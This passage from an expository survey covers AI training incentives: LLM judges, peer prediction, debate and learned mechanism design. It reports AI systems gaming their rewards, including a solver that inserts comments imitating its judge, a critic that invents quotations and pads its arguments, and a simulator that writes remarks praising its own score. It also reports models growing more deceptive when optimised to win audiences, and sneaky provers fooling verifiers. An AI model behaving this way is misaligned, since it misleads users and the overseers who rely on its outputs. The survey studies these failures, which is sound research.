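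The payoff in this game still comes from people's judgement. If most people prefer flattering or false messages to honest ones, the equilibrium will contain flattery and falsehoods. Training also requires far more comparisons than people can make, so a learned preference model has to stand in for people, as in *S-SPPO* (2026), a recent variant. A policy can exploit that model's mistakes just as it can exploit a reward model's.

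### Which remark deserved the reward?

In a long conversation, a single judgement at the end tells the learner little about which remarks helped. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, assigned credit to individual remarks with hindsight. They had OpenAI's models play both sides of scenes from SOTOPIA, the collection of social situations with private goals. GPT-4o then read each finished conversation and gave every utterance a share A between 0 and 1 for its contribution. The credit for utterance t is

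rₜ = G · Aₜ,

where G is the score for the whole scene. If a buyer scored 9 out of 10 for reaching his goal and a friendly question about the chair gets a share of 0.5, its credit is 4.5. The same procedure produces credit for building the relationship and for gaining information. The researchers rescaled the three kinds of credit to a common range and averaged them.

During training, nobody knows how a conversation will end, so a separate reward model learned to predict each utterance's credit from the conversation up to that point. Its predictions were the rewards used to train Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning. On SOTOPIA's 14 hardest scenarios, a version trained only by imitation scored 6.76 out of 10 for achieving its goals, and the full method scored 7.81. When GPT-4o assigned the credit without seeing the rest of the conversation, the score was 6.69, no better than imitation alone,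 so the whole benefit depended on hindsight. Giving each utterance the full score for the scene lowered the score to 5.61, presumably because poor remarks in successful conversations got as much credit as good ones.

Because GPT-4o both assigned the training credit and judged these tests, Yu and colleagues asked people to rate three of the agents. Sotopia-π, the first in the table, is an earlier method based on imitating highly rated conversations.

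| Agent | GPT-4o's score for goals | Human score for goals |
|---|---|---|
| Sotopia-π | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Credit for goals only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Credit for all three aspects (Sotopia-RL) | 7.81 | 5.89 |

GPT-4o rated the agent with credit for goals 0.37 points higher than Sotopia-π, and human raters gave it a similar lead of 0.39. GPT-4o rated the next agent a further 0.60 points higher, but people rated it only 0.09 higher. Yu and colleagues argue that their agent did not exploit its judge, because it also improved with other conversation partners and under other judge models. But language models may share the same blind spots. Early overoptimisation would produce this pattern, although three averages are too few to show that it occurred.

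The same comparison is a warning about how researchers usually validate LLM judges. GPT-4o's scores for the final agent had a correlation of 0.87 with people's scores, the highest of the three. A high correlation means the judge and people tend to rate the same conversations above others. The judge can still be almost two points too generous, or exaggerate the difference between two agents.

Yu and colleagues note that a misleading claim can help a negotiator get a better deal. A judge that rates each remark in hindsight, only by how much it contributed to the goal, should therefore give such a claim a lot of credit.

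### Scoring with checklists

LLM judges are also inconsistent. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) reports that these judges may give different scores even to nearly identical conversations. One response is to replace a general question such as "How good is this message?" with a written list of criteria, called a rubric.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, use rubrics for each message. A language model writes two to four yes-or-no criteria for each of six aspects:

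- progress towards the goal
- strategy
- attention to the relationship
- staying in character
- coherence
- the general quality of the turn

In the rent negotiation, a criterion for attention to the relationship might be whether the message acknowledges that the others would have to pay more. If a message meets two of three criteria, it scores 0.67 for that aspect. The model also classifies the conversation as early, middle or late and weights the aspects to match, with rapport counting more at the beginning and the goal more in the middle. The weighted average, multiplied by 0.3, is the reward for each turn, and the last turn also receives a reward for the final outcome. Like OMAR, SocialRL uses a learned estimate of future reward to assign credit to earlier turns.

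In one test scene, Ethan wants to get Benjamin to take his board game turns faster without spoiling the mood. As Ethan, the untrained model politely agrees with whatever Benjamin says, and Benjamin is the one who suggests a time limit. The trained model suggests a timer, accepts Benjamin's offer of ninety seconds, and later holds him to it. Both conversations get equally good relationship scores, but only the trained model achieves the goal.

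Wang and colleagues trained four small models and tested each with four partners. The share of goals achieved rose by an average of 9.2 percentage points across four benchmarks, two of which had their scores converted to percentages. The weakest model, Gemma-3-4B, accounted for a large part of the gain. On the main benchmark, the average gain was 10.7 points with it and 7.0 without it. GPT-5.5 still did better than all four trained models on that benchmark, achieving 69.0% of its goals compared with 59.6% for the best of them.

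The same tests include Sotopia-RL. The relationship scores in the table run from −1 to 1.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Goals achieved | Change in relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.3% | 0.31 |
| Sotopia-RL | 48.6% | 0.26 |
| SocialRL | 52.3% | 0.36 |

Sotopia-RL achieved more goals than the untrained model but improved relationships slightly less, while SocialRL did better than the untrained model on both measures. But SocialRL's designers ran this comparison, and LLM judges did the scoring.

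People rated 100 conversations to check the judges. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with the rubric scores for individual messages, 0.93 with the final scores for goals, and 0.95 with the final scores for relationships. This supports the use of rubrics, at least for judging conversations like these. But nobody tested whether people prefer talking to the trained models, and Sotopia-RL's results show that scores can correlate highly with human ratings and still overstate a model's improvement.

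Another weakness of rubrics in this design is that the model writes the criteria after seeing the message it is about to score, so two alternative messages may be scored on different criteria. Fixed criteria would avoid this but would be easier to game. The OdysSim simulator, for example, learned to add remarks that its relationship score should be perfect. Wang and colleagues report that, among other weaknesses, their trained models still tend to compromise too much and respond rigidly when the other side does something unexpected.

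### Winning customers, voters and readers

An LLM judge is told which qualities to look for, while a customer just picks a product. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what language models learn when the only aim is to be picked.

Researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign messages for political candidates, and social media posts about news events. The model wrote two texts from each factual source, such as a product description. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different personas, who each explained what they thought of both texts and chose one. The model learned to imitate the text that the majority preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what the audience had thought of both texts.

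El and Zou had the trained models compete against the untrained ones on new products, candidates and news events. They used GPT-4o to look for false or misleading statements, and its labels mostly matched a manual check of 100 examples. The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

| Setting and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Deceptive texts before | Deceptive texts after |
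|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One sales pitch described a watch case as soft silicone, but the product description did not mention the material. A post about a bombing reported 80 deaths, but the article reported at least 78. The share of campaign messages with populist rhetoric also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

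The simulated audience saw only the texts, not the sources, so an invented detail carried no penalty and could make the model's text more attractive. The reward had no term for truth, although it didn't reward lying directly, much like the tenant's reward of one point for every euro saved.

The size of the effect is less certain than it appears from the paper's abstract, which reports a 6.3% increase in sales together with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. These figures come from two different training methods, and the 14.0% is a relative increase from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more pitches in a thousand. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, flagging 1.8%, 2.5% and 2.5% of them before training and 2.7%, 2.5% and 2.5% afterwards, so the increase depends on a single low reading. The rise in false social media posts by Qwen is much better supported, because it is large and was nearly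 the same in all three checks. Llama's posts became more accurate with training, which El and Zou do not explain.

The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by traits such as age, education and income. Averaged over both models and both training methods, misleading sales claims and populism again increased, by 18% and 19%. Disinformation in the campaign messages did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

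To test whether the commercial gain was real, El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions and asked which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained Llama's description over the untrained one's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. The simulated customers had chosen it 55.9% of the time, so the simulation was accurate on this narrow question. But these people could not examine the product either, and they weren't spending their own money. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications, which might reduce the deception. A buyer who discovers that a watch case isn't silicone can return it and leave a bad review, but the model in this experiment was rewarded as soon as the customer chose its pitch.

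## Can truthful answers be rewarded when nobody knows the answer?

Some answers can be checked later, as when the buyer of a watch finds out what the case is made of. But a shop that asks reviewers whether its watches are any good, or a company that pays people to judge thousands of finished negotiations, may have nothing to check the answers against. Peer prediction, a method from economics for such cases, pays each person according to how their report relates to someone else's.

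### Paying raters to agree

Suppose half of the shop's watches are good and half are bad. Two raters try out the same watch without talking to each other, and each gets the right impression 80% of the time. The shop pays each of them one euro if their reports match.

Two honest raters match if both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so each has a 68% chance of payment. A rater who always says "good" matches an honest partner only 50% of the time, and one who reports the opposite of his impression matches 32% of the time. Neither rater gains by being dishonest while the other stays honest, so honesty is a Nash equilibrium. But if both always say "good", they match every time and earn the full euro without examining the watch.

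In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh found a way to remove this reward, and *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extends their mechanism. Raters judge several watches, and the shop subtracts the rate at which their reports on *different* watches match.

| What the two raters do | Match on the same watch | Match on different watches | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
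| One is honest, one always says "good" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both always say "good" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Both report the opposite of their impression | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both go by the box | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With two possible answers, raters now earn the most by reporting their impressions honestly, though they earn the same if both reverse their answers. The proof assumes that each rater has only one impression to report, so it doesn't cover other clues that both raters can see. Suppose half the watches come in a leather box, which has nothing to do with their quality. Raters who say "good" whenever they see leather earn 0.50, almost three times as much as honest ones. They don't have to conspire, because raters who sincerely mistake leather for a sign of quality earn the same amount.

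The subtraction also requires a supply of similar, unrelated items, as *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) explicitly assumes. When there are more than two possible answers, one widely used mechanism also requires the designer to know, for every pair of answers, whether one rater giving the first makes the other more likely to give the second, according to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021). *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) presents a mechanism that works without this knowledge and needs only twice as many questions as there are possible answers.

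### The Bayesian truth serum

Some questions come up only once. For these, Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. It asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. A person who gives answer k scores

log(xₖ / yₖ) + α Σⱼ xⱼ log(pⱼ / xⱼ).

xₖ is the share of people who gave answer k, yₖ is the average prediction of that share (a geometric mean), and pⱼ is the person's own prediction for answer j. The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. In an example from *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013), half the respondents choose an answer with an average predicted share of 25%, so it scores log 2, or 0.69. With a predicted share of 75%, it would score −0.41. The second term, weighted by α, rewards accurate predictions.

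Suppose many raters try the same watch. A rater who liked it should expect 68% of the others to like it too, while one who disliked it should expect only 32% to. Raters who disliked the watch lower the average prediction for "good", so a rater who liked it should expect "good" to be more common than the average prediction. If everyone else is honest, the first term of her score averages 0.13 if she says "good" and −0.43 if she says "bad". If everybody says "good" and predicts that everybody will, the score is log 1, which is zero.

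According to *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016), the proof requires a large group of respondents. Those with the same impression of the watch must draw the same conclusions from it, and the respondents' impressions must be independent of one another once the watch's true state is fixed. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls the need for so many respondents a major drawback.

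*Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) tested the method on thousands of online workers. Each worker flipped a coin five times in private and earned an extra cent for every head reported. Without the truth serum, 43% of the reported flips were tails. The share rose to 47% when the researchers told workers that an algorithm would assess their honesty and that the top third of scorers would receive 50 cents. Honest reports would have averaged 50%, so the treatment removed a little over half of the cheating.

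It is less clear that the scoring rule itself made people more honest. The workers in this experiment didn't see their scores or learn the formula. In a similar experiment with dice, showing the scores brought no significant improvement over just announcing the algorithm, so people may have behaved better because they thought a lie detector was being used. A fair coin is also a strange test of the theory, because one person's flips contain no information about anyone else's. The method has some support on more realistic questions. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) cites a 2013 study by Weaver and Prelec suggesting that it works better than a solemn oath when researchers ask people how much they value something.

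### Peer prediction with language models

Researchers have begun to use these payments as rewards for training language models. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score an answer by how much it helps a third model predict another model's answer to the same question. If S is the answer under evaluation and T is the other answer, S earns

log P(T | S) − log P(T),

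where P is the third model's estimated probability. If reading S raises the probability of T from 0.1 to 0.3, S earns log 3, or about 1.1.

Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over those with low scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the predicting model had only 135 million parameters and never saw the correct answers. Using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge worked less well. In separate tests, ordinary judges did worse than guessing at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

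The answers in the training experiment came from four copies of Llama, only one of which had instructions to deceive. The other three agreed with each other largely because they were trying to answer correctly. If most of the copies had told the same lie, that lie would have best predicted the other answers. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't cover collusion.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses the truth serum to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what the user wants to hear. The model, SmolLM3-3B, answered each true-or-false question 64 times after reading the user's opinion, and predicted how many people would answer "true". The 64 responses served as the group of respondents, and the truth serum score was the reward. When the user expressed an opinion, the model changed its answer on 23% of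 the test questions before training and 4% after. Its accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

On the same test, the method had little effect on three of the four other models the researchers tried. Rewarding only the predictions, and not the answers, reduced sycophancy almost as much as using the full score, which the researchers can't explain with their theory. Robust BTS, a variant with a stronger guarantee of honesty in small groups, did not reduce sycophancy significantly. Training on correct answers gave slightly better results with about one eightieth of the computation, so the truth serum makes sense only when those answers are unavailable.

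The reward also depends on what the model believes. If the model sincerely holds a common misconception, it earns the reward for honesty by reporting it. Sixty-four responses from one model are also far from independent, since they share the mistakes in its training data and can all rely on the same superficial cue.

### Two debaters and a judge

Debate uses a judge but tries to make the judge's task easier. Two copies of a model defend different answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model decides who wins. Training is two-player zero-sum self-play, with the judge's verdict replacing the rules that would determine the winner of a game. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

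Suppose the flatmates disagree with their landlord about who pays for a new boiler, and the lease is forty pages long. The landlord's debater quotes clause 14, under which tenants pay for repairs. The tenants' debater points out that clause 31 excludes heating. The judge only has to read those two clauses. If clause 31 says what the tenants' debater claims, the landlord's debater has to explain why the tenants should still pay.

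The minimax guarantee would apply to two debaters at equilibrium, but it concerns their chance of winning the verdict. Such debaters are truthful only if truth wins verdicts. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) describes the central premise of debate as the claim that truthful arguments are easier to defend against an opponent than false ones.

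Prover-verifier training is a related contest that also trains the judge. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained a small verifier to predict whether a solution was correct. "Helpful" provers learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and "sneaky" provers learned to write wrong ones that fooled it. As training went on, the helpful provers became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with little time to check the solutions judged the helpful provers' work more accurately as training progressed, but the sneaky provers' work less accurately.

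Researchers need problems with known answers to train the verifier, and can only hope that its skill carries over to problems whose answers are unknown. Training a model to produce easily checked solutions can also reduce its accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) therefore uses one fixed model to solve the problem and trains a second to rewrite the solutions in a form that is easier to check.

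### What judges learned from debates

The early evidence for debate came mostly from tests in which the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges answer questions about a hidden passage, and that more persuasive debaters helped more. Arnesen and colleagues then trained debaters by self-play on the same kind of question. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), this improved the judge's accuracy by about 4%. But when the judge could see everything, debate was not significantly better than asking the judge directly. So much of the early benefit may have come from quotations that gave the judge missing information, as clause 31 did, rather than from better reasoning about information the judge already had.

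*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested judges that could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree with the solution. In three of five pairs of models, debate improved the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 percentage points, compared with hearing only the solver defend its answer. It made no measurable difference in the other two.

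In the pairs where debate worked, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objection without testing it. Further rounds of rebuttal did not help. Elasky and colleagues point out that this explanation remains a hypothesis because there were only five pairs.

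Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also tested people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their judges chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. In the comparison condition, a single adviser argued for one of the two statements, whether or not it was true.

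| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate significantly improved people's accuracy (p = 0.028), but they still chose the wrong statement more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate after reading the debates, though this could be chance (p = 0.068). Most other model judges did not improve as people did.

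To find ways to mislead human judges, Liu and colleagues wrote debates about detective stories in which one side argued for the real culprit and the other for an innocent suspect. In some versions, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. Among 369 people, the tricks moved an average of 8.6% of verdicts towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick influenced at least one model judge, so tricks that weren't selected this way may have less effect. But training a debater would involve a similar selection, because it reinforces the arguments that win.

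### Training debaters to win

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker model judged each solution eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

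When the solver trained with the judge alone, it learned to cheat by inserting comments made to look like the judge's, at first occasionally and later in almost every solution. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic in the game, this cheating did not develop, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

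The critic also cheated. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing very long arguments, which the judge favoured. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to exploit the judge unless the designer restricts them. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

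In an additional test, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train a critic in two ways. The critic learned to say accurately whether a solution was right, but it made slow progress when it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. It was evidently much easier to train the critic to recognise the truth than to persuade a weak judge of it.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) also raises theoretical doubts. It shows that opposing debaters can be worse for learning than cooperating ones, and that slightly unreliable feedback from the judge can reduce accuracy disproportionately.

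### When is lying harder than telling the truth?

Peer prediction and debate both depend on lies being harder to sustain than the truth. In peer prediction, honest people who have seen the same object, such as a watch, can agree without any contact, while liars have to coordinate. In debate, a false claim about a document, such as a lease, conflicts with other statements in it, and an opponent can look for the conflict.

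These advantages hold when independent witnesses have seen the same thing, or when a judge can check the decisive detail. They disappear if the witnesses share a misleading clue or can agree on a story in advance, or if the detail is too hard to check. Suppose the landlord's debater presents a heating bill based on three years of meter readings, with an error somewhere in 400 lines of arithmetic. The tenants' debater may know that the total is wrong but be unable to find the error, and the judge then has to choose between two confident speakers. Debate theorists call this an obfuscated argument, and some newer versions of debate are designed to prevent it.

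Questions of value offer fewer such details. When the flatmates argue about whether to split the rent equally, by floor area or by income, a debater can point out the other's false statement about the size of a room. It can also point out an inconsistency, such as a flatmate who wants shares by income but refuses to count his own bonus. But once both sides have their facts right and apply their principles consistently, there may be no lie left to expose, and the verdict depends on the judge's existing values or on which speech sounds better. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find flattering or merely plausible arguments harder to detect on subjective questions. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that language models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs. That would favour true answers on factual questions where the models are usually right,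 but on the rent it would only favour the models' opinions.

The truth serum has a more modest use here, because a person can report an opinion honestly even if no opinion is correct. A survey of several thousand tenants could use it to find out which split people sincerely consider fair. It would not work in the flat, because three people are far too few and the high earner has no reason to think that his preference for equal shares makes the others more likely to prefer them too. He would also pay 400 euros a month less with equal shares than with shares by income, so a small bonus for honesty would give him little reason to answer truthfully. Even if all three reported their preferences honestly, the majority preferences would still form a cycle.

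## Can a system learn which incentives to set?

The flatmates could change what they gain or lose by their actions, instead of paying each other for honest opinions. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies such schemes. A designer chooses a goal, works out how self-interested people would respond to different rules, and picks rules that lead them to act in ways that serve the goal. Taxes, auctions and voting systems are all mechanisms.

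Economists usually derive a mechanism on paper, which works only if their model of the participants is simple. Researchers have also trained programs to find mechanisms by trial and error, using simulated participants that learn to respond to each mechanism.

### Two nested loops

Suppose the flatmates also share a heating bill. Heating one room for h hours a day costs 6h euros a month, and the warmth is worth 10h − h²/2 euros to the person in it. If they split the bill equally, an extra hour costs that person only 2 euros, because the other two pay the remaining 4. Each flatmate therefore heats for 8 hours, the point where another hour is worth 2 euros. The warmth is then worth 48 euros to each flatmate, and each pays 48 euros, so nobody is better off than with no heating.

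Now the flatmates install meters. Each pays a fraction φ of their own heating cost directly, and they split the rest equally. An extra hour costs its user 2 + 4φ euros, so each of them eventually heats for 8 − 4φ hours. When φ is 1, each heats for 4 hours, which are worth 32 euros to them and cost 24, so each gains 8 euros.

In general, the designer looks for

max over φ of W(π*(φ)),

where φ stands for the incentives, π*(φ) for the participants' policies once they have adapted to φ, and W for a measure of the welfare that results. A program can search for the answer with two nested loops. In the inner loop, the participants learn to do well for themselves under the current incentives. In the outer loop, the designer changes the incentives to raise W.

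The designer has to anticipate this learning. If the flatmates switch to φ = 1 but keep their old habits, all three still heat for 8 hours and pay 48 euros, so welfare is still zero. The same is true of every other φ. A designer that looked only at current behaviour would conclude that the meters make no difference. In fact φ affects welfare only through what the flatmates learn:

dW/dφ = (dW/dh) · (dh/dφ).

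At 8 hours, each extra hour lowers a flatmate's gain by about 4 euros a month, and raising φ reduces the hours. Both effects are negative, so their product is positive and the designer should raise φ.

### Looking ahead at someone else's learning

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, gave this ability to a planning program that sets extra rewards and punishments for two learners. The program assumes that each learner improves by gradient ascent, meaning small steps in the direction that raises its own reward fastest. It predicts the learners' next step and sets incentives that raise total welfare after that step. In the heating example, suppose each flatmate changes their hours by a quarter of the difference between what an extra hour is worth and what it costs. With φ at 1, the first step takes them from 8 hours to 7, and the gain rises from 0 to 3.50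 euros, so predicting one step ahead is enough to show that the meters help.

The researchers tested three games in which two players each cooperate or defect. In all three, both players get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 points and the cooperator gets 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, the defector gets 3.5 and the cooperator gets 2. In Stag Hunt, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets 0, so the only reason to defect is fear that the other player will.

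| Chance that both cooperate | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With the planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| After switching the planner off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

Cooperation survives without the planner in Stag Hunt because it is a Nash equilibrium there. In the other two games, the planner has to stay active. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it first rewards cooperation and then switches to punishing defection, so it rarely has to step in once defection is rare.

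In these experiments, the planner had access to the learners' internal parameters, which no designer could have with people. Baumann and colleagues describe how to estimate the parameters from observed actions but leave testing that method to future work. The planner also did worse when it had to estimate the value of outcomes from samples of play, with cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma reaching only 61.3%.

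In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) let the agents reward each other instead of using a central planner. In their two-player Escape Room game, one agent has to pull a lever, losing 1 point, before the other can leave through a door and earn 10. If the second agent gives the first slightly more than 1 point, both are better off. Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble learning to give this reward, because the giver loses points immediately, while the recipient changes its behaviour only after many more games.

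In their method, the payer therefore lets the recipient learn from a payment, plays again, and then calculates how the payment changed the recipient's policy and, through it, the payer's own reward. The method assumes that recipients learn by gradient ascent and value a payment like any other reward. People don't always value payments this way. A flatmate might be insulted by an offer of 5 euros for cleaning the bathroom. In the basic version, the payer has access to the recipients' parameters. In another version, the payer builds a model of the recipients from their observations, actions and rewards.

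Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same idea to a central designer. In a version of Escape Room with five agents, two must pull the lever so that the other three can leave. The best possible total is about 26 points, which is 30 for leaving minus 2 for the lever and slightly more than 2 in payments. The method reached this total, while a designer trained by ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in only one of eight runs. Here too the participants must learn by gradient ascent, and their rewards must change smoothly with the incentives. The designer also needs the participants' parameters, although Yang and colleagues suggest that it could use behavioural clones instead.

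*The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) makes the fewest assumptions. Its designer adds up welfare over the participants' whole learning period, including the time before they have adapted. One version calculates how each change to the mechanism affects every later learning step. Another makes small random changes to the mechanism and moves towards those that increased welfare, so it doesn't need to know how the participants learn. Even so, the participants used in training were simple gradient learners.

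Balaguer and colleagues tested a mechanism from the first version on 236 groups of four people, who played ten rounds of an investment game. The mechanism produced more welfare than the standard schemes, as it had in simulation. When someone dropped out, the software played random moves in their place. These moves made up 39% of all responses, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis, but the people who stayed had still played alongside them.

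### Taxes in a simulated economy

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) used two-level learning to set income taxes. Four simulated workers move around a map, gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. They differ in skill, which determines how much a house earns them. Each worker is rewarded for coins, with each extra coin adding less, and penalised for labour. A planner sets tax rates for seven income brackets in each of ten periods, and the workers share the revenue equally. The planner sees the workers' incomes but not their skills.

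The planner's main objective was total income multiplied by equality, where equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient (0 if everyone has the same amount of money, higher if a few people have most of it). The planner and workers learned at the same time, which made training unstable because every tax change altered what the workers should do. The researchers therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then gradually raised the highest tax rate the planner could set from 10% to 100%.

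The main comparison was with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best tax rate on an extra euro at income z as

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + α(z)e(z)).

G(z) is the weight the designer gives to an extra euro for people who earn more than z, relative to the average person. α(z) compares the number of people who earn about z with the number who earn more. The elasticity e(z) is the percentage by which income rises when people keep 1% more of each extra euro. With G at 0.4, α at 2 and e at 0.5, the best rate is 37.5%. If people respond half as strongly, with e at 0.25, the best rate rises to 54.5%.

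In the simulation, the learned taxes scored 16% higher than the Saez formula on the product of income and equality. Compared with no taxes, they raised equality by 47% and lowered total income by 11%. The learned taxes still did well even though the workers learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes.

In a second *AI Economist* paper, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) also tested the planner in an economy where each worker makes a single decision and nobody trades. The Saez formula is optimal there, and the planner learned nearly the same rates without being given the formula. This is good evidence that the method can find an optimum. In the larger economy, the learned taxes beat the formula by 12% on income times equality and by 8% on a weighted sum of the workers' utilities.

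However, the method may be hard to reproduce. When Yang and colleagues built their own version of the AI Economist for a smaller map, it never did better in the long run than a simple copy of US federal tax rates. They blame settings that are hard to tune, but they were also promoting a rival method.

Early in one run, their own designer taxed skilled workers so heavily that everybody ended up with almost the same income. The workers hadn't yet adjusted, so they kept working and the welfare score reached its peak. Once they learned that effort didn't pay, economic activity fell to its lowest level of the run. It recovered after the designer changed the rates. The designer failed to predict this drop because it looked only one learning step ahead.

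### The AI Economist's test with people

Zheng and colleagues also had people play a simplified version of the economy for real money. They turned off trading because they had no usable interface for it, and counted only building houses as labour. Groups of four played five-minute games under four tax systems: no taxes, US federal rates, the Saez formula's average rates, and one fixed schedule from the AI Economist. The researchers did not retrain that schedule, but they divided its income thresholds by three because people produced less than the simulated workers.

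The AI schedule did about as well as Saez on income times equality and significantly better than no taxes. The 16% advantage from the simulation did not reappear, but this fixed schedule was simpler than the policy that had produced that advantage. In a second set of games, the AI schedule scored significantly higher than all three alternatives on a welfare measure that gives more weight to people with less money.

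The researchers excluded 14 of 125 games because total income was below 1,000 coins, mostly to remove games with connection problems or inactive players. But total income was also one of the outcomes, so the exclusions might have hidden games in which a tax discouraged work. People also blocked others from reaching wood and stone, and sometimes trapped them in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do.

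### A mechanism that people vote for

In the AI Economist, the researchers decided what counted as welfare and the simulated workers learned from scratch. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) instead trained the designer to win votes and had it practise with imitations of people.

Four people play an investment game. Every round, one of them receives 10 coins and the other three receive the same smaller amount, such as 4 (in one condition, everyone gets 10). Each player decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a mechanism divides it among the players. The researchers compared three standard ways to do this:

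- *Strict egalitarian:* everyone gets an equal share.
- *Libertarian:* each player gets back 1.6 times what they put in.
- *Liberal egalitarian:* the shares are proportional to the fraction of their coins that players put in.

Suppose Lena has 10 coins and puts in 5, while Max, Nora and Omar have 4 each and put in 4, 2 and 0. The fund contains 11 coins and grows to 17.6. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the fractions are 1/2, 1, 1/2 and 0, which add up to 2, so a fraction of 1 earns 17.6 / 2 = 8.8 coins. The table shows each player's coins at the end of the round, including those they kept.

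| Player | Put in | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 5 of 10 | 9.4 | 13.0 | 9.4 |
| Max | 4 of 4 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Nora | 2 of 4 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| Omar | 0 of 4 | 8.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

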